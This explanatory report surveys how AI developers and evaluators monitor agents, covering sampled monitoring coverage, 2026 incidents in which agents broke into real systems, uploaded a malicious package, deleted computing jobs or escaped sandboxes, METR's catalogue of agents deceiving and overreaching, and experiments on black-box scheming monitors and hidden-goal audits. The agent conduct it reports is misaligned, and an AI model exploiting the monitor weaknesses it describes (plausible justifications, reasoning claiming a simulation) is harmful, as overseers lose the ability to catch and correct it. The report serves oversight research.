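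According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR argues that independent investigators should be able to go beyond transcripts by running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

### How much developers read

Developers have the fullest records, but they don't read all of them. Most of their published monitoring is offline, meaning that another AI model reviews transcripts after the agent has acted and people look at the worst cases. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) sets out how much of its internal traffic Anthropic covered:

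| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

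About half of the text from agent software reached a monitor that read both prompt and output. A second stage filtered out false positives and sent about 50 runs a week to researchers. That figure doesn't show how many of the 50 were real problems, or how many real problems the filter removed.

The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred on traffic sampled at 0.2%. The chance of detecting such an incident depends on whether the company samples whole runs or single requests. If it samples whole runs, even a perfect monitor would have a 1 in 500 chance of reading any given incident. If it samples single requests, the monitor would have a 63% chance of reading at least one request from a run of 500. A late request may also include the conversation so far, so the monitor could see earlier steps.

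Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that offline monitoring now extends to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

The published rates of misbehaviour are low. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for the model Mythos Preview, gives these results from offline monitoring:

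- Getting round restrictions: under 0.01% of completions
- Escalating a subagent's permissions: under 0.01%
- Clear dishonesty: under 0.0002%
- Unauthorised data transfer: under 0.0002%

A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one run. If runs average 200 completions and each affected run contains one bad one, a rate of 0.01% of completions means that 2% of runs are affected. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception, but these figures, like OpenAI's, include only what the monitor recognised.

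### Why agreement with employees doesn't measure missed cases

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 assessment by the governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't judge how well either company's monitoring works from the information published. GovAI knows of no other developer that has published anything about its offline monitoring.

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence that the monitor catches most misbehaviour if employees notice only obvious cases. For example, 20 of 100 bad runs might be obvious and 80 subtle. If the monitor flagged all 20 obvious runs and 8 subtle ones, and employees reported 10 of the obvious ones, the monitor would have flagged every reported run but missed 72 bad ones.

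| | Bad runs | Flagged by the monitor | Reported by employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Subtle | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 28 | 10 |

The monitor has flagged all 10 of the cases that employees noticed, but only 28 of the 100 bad runs. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. The same method would give $28\times10/10=28$ bad runs in total here, missing the other 72. It works only if the two catches are independent, and these are not, because the cases that employees notice are the ones that are easiest for the monitor to catch.

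Both companies also test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. This at least gives them cases with known answers. Anthropic reports how often the monitor flags these transcripts, but not how often they survive the later filters and reach a person. The difference could be large, because the losses multiply:

$$D = c\,m\,k\,r$$

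Here $D$ is the share of attacks that the company recognises, $c$ is the share of traffic that the monitor covers, $m$ is the share of covered attacks that it flags, $k$ is the share of flagged attacks that the filters keep, and $r$ is the share of kept attacks that reviewers recognise. With $c=0.5$, $m=0.9$, $k=0.6$ and $r=0.8$, the company would recognise only about 22% of attacks, although it could truthfully publish a detection rate of 90%.

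GovAI recommends that companies report coverage for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. Its last recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the other figures mean little otherwise. Anthropic's coverage table goes some way towards the first. (The next section covers how accurately monitors perform in experiments.)

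Test results also need careful wording. Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publication to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

### How incidents came to light

Several serious incidents in 2026 reached their overseers by some route other than routine monitoring of transcripts:

| Incident | How the overseer found it | Delay |
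|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agents break into outside systems, from April | Review of stored transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar case | About three months for the earliest |
| An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 does the same, in January | Staff assembling transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| AISI's test agents act against real targets, in July | Unusual network traffic | Days |
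| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, in July | Investigation after the intrusion | At least a week |
| An unmonitored agent at Anthropic deletes a large number of computing jobs | The jobs were gone | Not published |

Anthropic's July report states that the company began its review on 23 July. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber-security evaluations in which the model might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The automated search used to select the transcripts had missed some of the relevant ones. Staff discovered the gap in August while preparing the records requested by METR, and this led them to the fourth incident before METR had read any of the records.

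Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and nothing else as severe. That is fewer than two runs in 100 million, although many of the transcripts recorded ordinary work that offered little opportunity for an attack.

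thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes the obvious criticism. Anthropic's argument that its models are safe relies partly on the claim that monitoring would reveal widespread misbehaviour, but the company had not noticed real break-ins until another company's disclosure prompted it to look. I think the criticism is fair as far as routine monitoring goes. The later searches do show the value of keeping transcripts, since nobody could have found a January incident in August without them.

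Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it. A new offline monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed this case because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

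In this case the reasoning made the monitor's judgement worse, and it had also misled people. In its first report, Anthropic accepted that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. The company later said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. An overseer who saw only the actions would not have been falsely reassured, though they would have had no explanation for the upload.

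eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that AISI was not continuously monitoring its agents but noticed traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Ten of the 122 runs of one challenge involved unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. A network alarm that used no information about the agents' goals was enough to stop the test, because research systems had little innocent reason to use Tor.

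An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted jobs on the cluster. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs. ai.rud.is points out that the company can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

Logging can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, for eleven months, disabled both the filters on contractors' conversations and the recording of anything the filters would have flagged. The case involved people's conversations rather than agents' actions, but an agent monitor could fail the same way. An overseer who saw an empty list of flags could not tell from it whether the agent had behaved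 well or the monitor had been off.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published an assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used and monitored agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

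METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. They came from three sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

The second and third rows cover public documents, which METR searched with a language model. Anthropic's count of 21 incidents partly reflects how much the company publishes, so it doesn't show that its models misbehave more than others. METR's own 18 incidents are a selection. Its evaluations turned up more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, but it listed only the most interesting and left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

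METR scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. It found both in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found that agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This suggests that the first goal for an overseer to consider, in addition to the declared task, is appearing to have completed it.

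None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR says routine monitoring could have caught every case. This finding partly reflects how METR collected the incidents, because an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report, and agents in the July 2026 intrusion spoofed their transcripts on a small scale.

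METR also tested a monitoring system by having one of its researchers spend three weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a misaligned model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR infers that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat, because these models need to reason in writing to solve hard problems. An outside overseer with only telemetry can't read that writing, so it lacks this protection.

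### The case for reading logs in evaluations

Companies often use benchmark scores to decide whether to deploy an agent, but these scores usually record only whether it completed each task. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should analyse the logs as well. A score can be too high because the agent found the answer online, or too low because a tool was broken. The agent can also take a dangerous step on the way to a correct result without the score showing it.

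They demonstrate this on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative for a simulated customer. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had language models review the logs, and then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty, with contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or grading. Averaged across 13 models, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% after the faulty tasks were removed. An increase of about this size would be expected if the agents had almost never passed the faulty tasks consistently.

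The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in when a customer pressed for a refund or upgrade that company policy didn't allow, even though the two had similar scores.

The method depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Database deletions by a coding agent are rare and easy to verify, so a search for them can tolerate false alarms and should aim to miss as few deletions as possible. Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing explicit criteria and checking the automated labels against human judgements on logs that were not used to develop the criteria. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) starts by defining the purpose of the analysis and the context of the run. In its worked example of 40 hacking challenges, that context includes the fact that nobody had explicitly told the agents they were being evaluated.

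One objection to reading logs is the cost. A single run can exceed a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and evaluators may have to read it several times while refining their criteria. They might learn more by spending the money on extra tests. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a monitor reads each log only a few times, whereas the agent processes its growing context at every step. A cheap first filter, as in Anthropic's search, also reduces the cost, but anything it discards goes unread.

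Another objection is that the language models reading the logs also make mistakes, so their judgements must be evaluated too. Kirgis and colleagues think that looking for one specified behaviour is much easier than completing a long task. This is plausible when the behaviour is deleting a database, but less convincing when the agent has a covert goal, because the evaluator may not know which behaviour to specify. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account of a simulation had been built to look for recklessness.

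Companies also worry that logs will expose trade secrets, customers' private data or the answers to benchmark tasks. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. But evaluators may need a removed file name or email address to tell an authorised action from a theft.

Privacy and monitoring conflict most directly over how long a provider keeps data. Some customers buy services on the condition that the provider keeps none. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. The company says it caught several attacks on customers only by looking across many requests. Keeping data for 30 days would still not be long enough to find incidents like the one from January, which came to light seven months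 later.

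## Experiments on spotting covert goals from actions alone

Experimenters plant covert goals themselves so that they can count the covert runs a monitor misses. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, using monitors with roughly the access an outside overseer would have. The monitors saw user messages, tool calls and tool outputs, but none of the agent's reasoning text.

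Each monitor was a language model with written instructions. It read a finished run and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If the monitor refused or gave no usable score, the run got a 5. Storf and colleagues left out the agent's reasoning text because it can be illegible or misrepresent how the agent reached its decision, and because future models may not write any.

The monitors were meant to detect "scheming", which the paper defines as pursuing a goal that conflicts with the assigned task while actively deceiving the overseers about it. An agent that openly neglects its task doesn't count as scheming, and neither does one that lies while doing what it was asked.

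### Inventing runs to learn from

Frontier models rarely scheme unprompted, so Storf and colleagues tuned their monitors on 2,000 synthetic runs, half of which showed covert scheming. They produced 1,000 of the runs with a method called STRIDE, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a whole run in one go, including the simulated computer's replies. Claude Sonnet 4 rated how realistic the run looked, and Gemini rewrote it until the rating reached 7 out of 10. At first, Claude judged the misbehaviour itself unrealistic and Gemini's rewrites removed it, so the researchers told both models to leave the misbehaviour alone.

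The other 1,000 came from a method called Gloom, in which one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the agent and another played the computer. Gloom can also include an innocent agent prompted to be clumsy, so that the monitor has to distinguish an accident from sabotage.

If a filter for bad examples looks for scheming with the same information as the monitor, it will miss the same cases, and the remaining data will make the monitor look more accurate than it is. Storf and colleagues therefore gave the filter the planted goal and used it only to confirm that the run carried out that goal.

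The test used 7,500 runs by real agents in ControlArena, an open-source collection of test environments. The runs were split equally between five environments and three agent models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). In half of the runs, the agent had a secret task as well as its declared one. The researchers deleted the secret instruction from the record, then checked automatically whether the agent had completed the secret task, so the labels didn't depend on another model's judgment. If the task was to sabotage a monitoring function, for instance, they ran the function afterwards to see what it did.

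### Scoring only the useful part of the curve

An overseer can't use a monitor that flags half of all innocent runs, so Storf and colleagues ignored that part of the ROC curve. They measured the area under the curve only for false positive rates up to 0.20, and divided by 0.20 to put the result on a familiar scale:

$$\text{partial area}=\frac{1}{0.20}\int_0^{0.20} d(f)\,df$$

Here $d(f)$ is the detection rate when the monitor wrongly flags a share $f$ of innocent runs. The partial area is the average detection rate over that range. Random scoring gives $d(f)=f$, and therefore a partial area of 0.1, while a perfect monitor scores 1.0.

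The monitors gave scores from 1 to 10 instead of yes-or-no verdicts because of this measure. Suppose a monitor that answers only yes or no flags 90% of covert runs and 40% of innocent ones. An overseer who can tolerate flags on only 20% of innocent runs would have to ignore half of the flags at random, and would catch 45% of the covert runs. In one comparison on the invented runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a partial area of 0.27 with yes-or-no answers, 0.50 when the researchers averaged five such answers, and 0.91 with a single score from 1 to 10.

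### A plateau after light tuning

Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts with each of three monitor models and picked the combination that performed best on the invented runs. On the 7,500 test runs, the combination chosen using Gloom had a partial area of 0.853, and the one chosen using STRIDE had 0.866. The monitors had never seen the test environments, so some signs of scheming in the invented runs must also occur when real agents act.

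Further tuning of the prompts helped little. The researchers edited them by hand for up to three rounds and also had optimisation software rewrite them, but only hand-editing on STRIDE significantly improved on the best original prompt. An instruction that fixed one kind of mistake tended to cause another. For example, telling a model to be more suspicious of deleted files changes how it reads every run. Some care with the wording does help, since a one-sentence request for a suspicion score had a partial area of 0.735, compared with 0.895 for the best prompt in the paper.

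The plateau may arise because the invented runs differ too much from real ones. Storf and colleagues tested this by tuning a monitor on 1,000 separate runs from ControlArena itself. This brought no improvement, as the monitor's partial area on the test was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83). However, they used only some of the environments and one round of hand-editing, so a more thorough attempt might do better.

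They also tried retraining a monitor instead of rewording its prompt. With Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights are public, choosing the best prompt raised the partial area by 0.19, and training the model on the 2,000 invented runs gave no significant further gain. The results for each environment, which the paper reports only for Kimi, are more informative than the overall figure:

| Environment | Declared task, for example | Hidden task, for example | Partial area, untuned | Partial area, best of 15 prompts |
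|---|---|---|---|---|
| BashBench | Extract error logs | Run a malicious script | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| AgentDojo | Transfer money | Leak account details | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Infrastructure-as-Code | Add cloud storage | Create a secret administrator account | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| SHADE Arena | Schedule a meeting | Forward private emails | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| RogueEval | Change code that runs a model | Disable oversight logging | 0.43 | 0.75 |

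The monitor was almost perfect at spotting a malicious script but much worse at spotting an agent interfering with its own oversight, which an overseer would least want to miss. The SHADE Arena figure is probably too high, because Kimi's length limit excluded 45% of its runs, and long runs are likely to be harder.

Training was more successful in a follow-up paper, *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection*. A trained version of Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, detected scheming better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small models that relied on prompts alone. An outside overseer could run such a monitor on its own machines, without sending confidential logs to an AI company.

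### What the monitors noticed and missed

Storf and colleagues read the better monitors' explanations for their scores. Successful detections often relied on code that was more complicated than the job required, or on a mismatch between what the agent told the user and what its tools did. Other cues were code that treated one special case differently for no good reason, and comments or names that revealed the agent's intent, such as a reference to keeping something "subtle".

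That last cue probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because an agent with a goal of its own might be more discreet. These agents had been told to hide something, and traces of that instruction appeared in their work. *SHADE Arena*, the 2025 paper that introduced one of the five environments, likewise found that agents often mentioned their secret task during long runs.

In the cases the monitors got wrong, the agent had supplied an innocent reason for its actions. Sometimes it disclosed a suspicious action and described it as harmless, and other times it had a plausible technical justification or seemed to be trying too hard to help.

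One of the invented runs shows how little the actions may reveal about an agent's purpose. A user asks an agent to test two models on several benchmarks, including a new set of 1,250 safety questions. The agent finds that 58 entries repeat a question with a different difficulty rating, and each time it keeps the easier version. It then tells the user that it has improved the data quality. The run counts as covert because Gemini had instructions to write an agent that rigs safety research. The log shows that the agent departed from the declared task, but a well-meaning analyst could have taken the same steps and written the same report.

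### How much the reasoning text would add

If some covert runs look like honest work, no improvement to an action-only monitor will separate the two, which would help explain the plateau. Storf and colleagues' comparison with monitors that also read the reasoning text supports this explanation, although they describe the result only in words. Reading the reasoning helped when the agent revealed its hidden task there and nothing in the tool calls corresponded to it. Every covert run in the test had completed its hidden task, so the log must have contained the actions that completed it, even though they didn't look like evidence.

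METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measures how much it helps monitors to see an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. With GPT-5 as the agent, access to the reasoning raised the monitors' catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be partly because METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, but the monitors also caught Claude very often from its actions alone, which left less room for improvement. Overseers therefore can't assume that reasoning text will help as much with one agent as it did with another.

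Actions can also become less informative when a model isn't trying to hide anything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied small models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. Monitors that saw only the final answers did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning. In some examples, a model that made more passes gave a shorter answer that no longer explained how a cue in the prompt had influenced it, though its reasoning still did. The paper presents these examples as hand-picked illustrations and doesn't treat them as intentional concealment.

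OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two imperfect proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

### What the test runs leave out

Storf and colleagues assigned the hidden task in each covert run, and they picked tasks so egregious that reasonable people wouldn't disagree about them. This makes the labels reliable, but it leaves out milder cases such as the agent that looked up a published bug fix. Because the hidden tasks were assigned, the monitors learned to recognise agents carrying out someone else's instructions, which may not resemble an agent acting on a goal it acquired in training.

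The researchers also dropped about 49% of the runs in which they had assigned a hidden task, because the agent hadn't completed it. Keeping 3,750 covert runs would have meant discarding roughly 3,600. Their reason is sound, since the check can't distinguish an agent that tried and failed from one that ignored the instruction. But an overseer would want to catch failed attempts too. If a monitor catches 85% of the completed tasks, and every dropped run was a real attempt, its detection rate across all attempts could be anywhere from 43%, if it would have missed every failed attempt, to 92%, if it would have caught them all. Failed attempts might be easier to spot because they are clumsier, or harder because they leave less evidence.

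How researchers generate their covert runs can matter more than any of this. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only how they generated the attempts. One monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of the successful attacks, according to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), so a company could truthfully publish either figure. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that the test covered 30 tasks and used a retired OpenAI monitor that could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Griffin and colleagues argue that a measured miss rate is informative about real use only if the evaluator can separately justify why the test cases are a good stand-in, and they consider that an unsolved problem.

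Storf and colleagues' agents also date from 2025. In AISI's more recent tests, Taylor and colleagues found that newer models more often got past a monitor that read only their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, gives the figures for the weakest of the simulated sandboxes. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its episodes. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

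### Precision when covert runs are rare

Half of the runs in Storf and colleagues' test were covert, and a partial area of 0.866 is hard to translate to a setting where few are. A monitor would get that score if it caught 86.6% of covert runs at every false positive rate, or if it caught none until the false positive rate reached 2.7% and all of them after that. If an overseer can flag only 1% of innocent runs, the first monitor would catch 86.6% of covert runs and the second would catch none. The paper plots the full curves but doesn't give a detection rate at any particular false positive rate.

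METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) does state one. The dataset contains 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models, and the task was to spot agents that gamed their tests or deliberately underperformed. With a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of such cases. Taking the upper figure, the base-rate formula gives these results for a million runs:

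| Share of runs that are covert | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

At the lowest base rate, about 1 flag in 560 is correct. An overseer with only telemetry should expect an even smaller share of correct flags, because METR's monitors read the agents' reasoning where it was available.

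Raising the threshold would reduce false flags, but only to a point, because scores stop at 10. If 1% of innocent runs score 10, then flagging only the runs with that score still gives a false positive rate of 1%.

Even a perfect result on a test of this size couldn't prove that a monitor is precise enough. Storf and colleagues had 3,750 innocent runs. If a monitor had flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,250, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if 1 run in 10,000 were covert and the monitor detected 90% of covert runs, only about a tenth of its flags would be correct. About half would be correct at a false positive rate of 1 in 11,000, but showing that the rate is below that level, at the same confidence, would take about 33,000 innocent runs with no false alarms.

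### Joining weak signs within a run

An action can be harmless by itself and still be part of a harmful sequence. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent first searches the customer database, which is reasonable, and a monitor that checks one action at a time would probably approve every later action too.

SafetyDrift treats the run as a series of states, two kinds of which are final: a violation and a safe finish. It estimates how often agents move from one state to another, then calculates the chance $h_i$ that an agent now in state $i$ will eventually reach a violation:

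$$h_i=\sum_j p_{ij}\,h_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $h$ is the chance of an eventual violation, which is 1 at a violation and 0 at a safe finish. Suppose an agent has read private records, and each further step has a 10% chance of a violation, a 30% chance of a safe finish and a 60% chance of no change. Then $h=0.1+0.6h$, so the chance of an eventual violation is 25%, compared with 10% for the next step alone.

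The monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, which is useful if someone can then stop the run. Its false positive rate was 11.8%. But violations were common in these experiments, since every agent eventually committed one if left unsupervised. If only 1 run in 10,000 contained a violation, the same rates would make about 1 flag in 1,250 correct. The method also predicts harm rather than intent, and an agent can drift into leaking data without a covert goal.

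### Joining weak signs across runs

Combining evidence from many runs could do more to overcome a low base rate. Suppose 1 agent in 10,000 has a covert goal, and a particular sign is three times as common in that agent's runs as in an honest agent's. Seeing the sign once raises the probability of a covert goal to only 0.03%. Seeing it in ten runs out of ten multiplies the odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and raises the probability to 86%.

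The calculation assumes that the runs are independent evidence. An honest agent with a habit of writing needless helper functions will write them in every run, so seeing them ten times is little more evidence than seeing them once. The overseer also needs to know that the ten runs came from the same agent.

Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, built a system called Meerkat to search for evidence of this kind. It groups similar runs together, and an AI agent then explores the groups, compares runs and gives each one a score for how likely it is to belong to a violation. In the hardest tests, someone had split a harmful job into six requests that looked harmless separately and were scattered among many innocent ones. The table shows average precision for these tests and for one on cheating at programming tasks:

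| Test | Model used | Meerkat | Reading one run at a time | AI agent without the grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, 6 of 120 runs | Qwen3.5 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Cyberattack, 6 of 120 runs | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Cyberattack, 6 of 600 runs | Qwen3.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Cheating, up to 5 of 100 runs | Qwen3.5 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

For the attack hidden among 600 runs, reading one run at a time scored about 0.01, no better than random ranking. Comparing runs clearly helps with a job that someone has split up. It is less clear whether the grouping helps. The plain AI agent did much better than Meerkat in two cyberattack tests in the detailed results, although Stein and colleagues write that Meerkat outperformed plain agents in all settings.

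Meerkat's advantage over reading one run at a time nearly vanished on the test closest to a covert goal. The test used 403 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did office and booking tasks on a computer, some of them with a secret side task. The researchers removed the model's reasoning text and the secret instructions. Meerkat's average precision was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for reading one run at a time. A small difference makes sense because each act of sabotage was complete within a single run. Difficulty varied widely by task. Nine of the 17 tasks had an AUC of at least 0.99, but one about checking staff attendance had an AUC of 0.37, which is worse than random.

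Repeating the same audit can give a different result. On one cyberattack hidden among 600 runs, Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat ten times at each of four levels of effort, and counted an audit as successful if its AUC was above 0.5. One audit in ten succeeded at the lowest level and five in ten at the highest, which used 13 times as much reasoning. The failed audits mostly ranked the runs involved in the attack below the harmless ones. An overseer who didn't already know which runs were involved couldn't tell whether an audit had succeeded. Meerkat is also vulnerable to an adversary who knows how it works. In a test on ten cases, such an adversary cut its average precision from 0.10 to 0.01.

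It has nonetheless found real misconduct in public logs. In 464 successful runs of CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, it found 16 in which the agent had cheated, about four times the rate earlier audits had estimated. It also examined 364 successful runs from the top entry on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The entry's software had given the agent a file of instructions, and for two tasks the file contained the exact answer. When Stein and colleagues replaced the results of all runs that mentioned such files with results from the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and the entry dropped to 14th place. They attribute the cheating to the developers, because the agent had only used a file that the software gave it.

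## Experiments on naming an agent's goal, and what intervention adds

In the Terminal-Bench case, a file of instructions showed that the developers, not the agent, were responsible for the cheating. Most flagged runs contain no such file. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who investigate why models misbehave, describes two versions of an agent that has to repay a friend called Thompson and sends the money to "thompsom" instead. One version has secret instructions to pay the wrong account. In the other, which has no such instructions, the researchers have changed every "thompson" in the agent's records to "thompsom". Flagging both payments is enough for a monitor, but naming the agent's goal requires telling the two versions apart.

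Why an agent acted affects what overseers should do next. Suppose an agent deletes code that monitors it. If it was trying to make the system faster, the post suggests, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter. The post calls a harmful action a mistake if the agent didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the agent knowingly violated the user's intent.

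Some researchers have tried to tell such cases apart only by watching the agent, while others have questioned it, changed its environment or examined its activations.

### Watching an agent cross a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B on the very simple goal of reaching a marked square on a grid. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. On 7×7 grids, 97% of its moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 79% on 15×15 grids. The figure was 100% on grids without walls and 67% in mazes. Someone who saw only the mazes might have doubted that the agent was trying to reach the square.

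Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid made no significant difference, and neither did swapping the start and the goal. This counts against rival explanations such as a preference for moving right. An agent would fail such a test if it kept walking to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. Project Telos, the research project behind the study, concludes that such an agent was never aiming for the goal itself.

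Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the agent needed it to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest path went towards it. However, only about 3% of all its moves were off the path, and half of those might have gone towards the key by chance. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

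An observer who considered "collect keys" as a candidate goal would find some support for it in these runs, although nobody had given the agent that goal. The runs were also unusually informative because the researchers could build a grid with a useless key, whereas an overseer reading logs has to wait for such a case to occur.

### Questioning a model with a planted goal

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim and another group tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's aim was to exploit the way its training rewarded it, and they trained it further to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. The team that failed was the only one limited to ordinary queries. One failure is weak evidence about the effect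 of access, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

Human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that its investigator agent found the model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read a model's internals. It tended to stick to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

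If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of success, four attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time, so a system that ran many attempts should have succeeded more than 42% of the time. Either the copies made the same mistakes, or the system sometimes failed to recognise the right answer when a copy found it. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game, so both figures may be too high. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning, and an outside overseer seldom has either.

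AuditBench, a newer and broader test, contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of flattering users. All had extra training not to confess. The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Needs internals? | Success rate |
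|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Many passages of raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | No | 53.2% |
| Many replies that the model had to begin with chosen words | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

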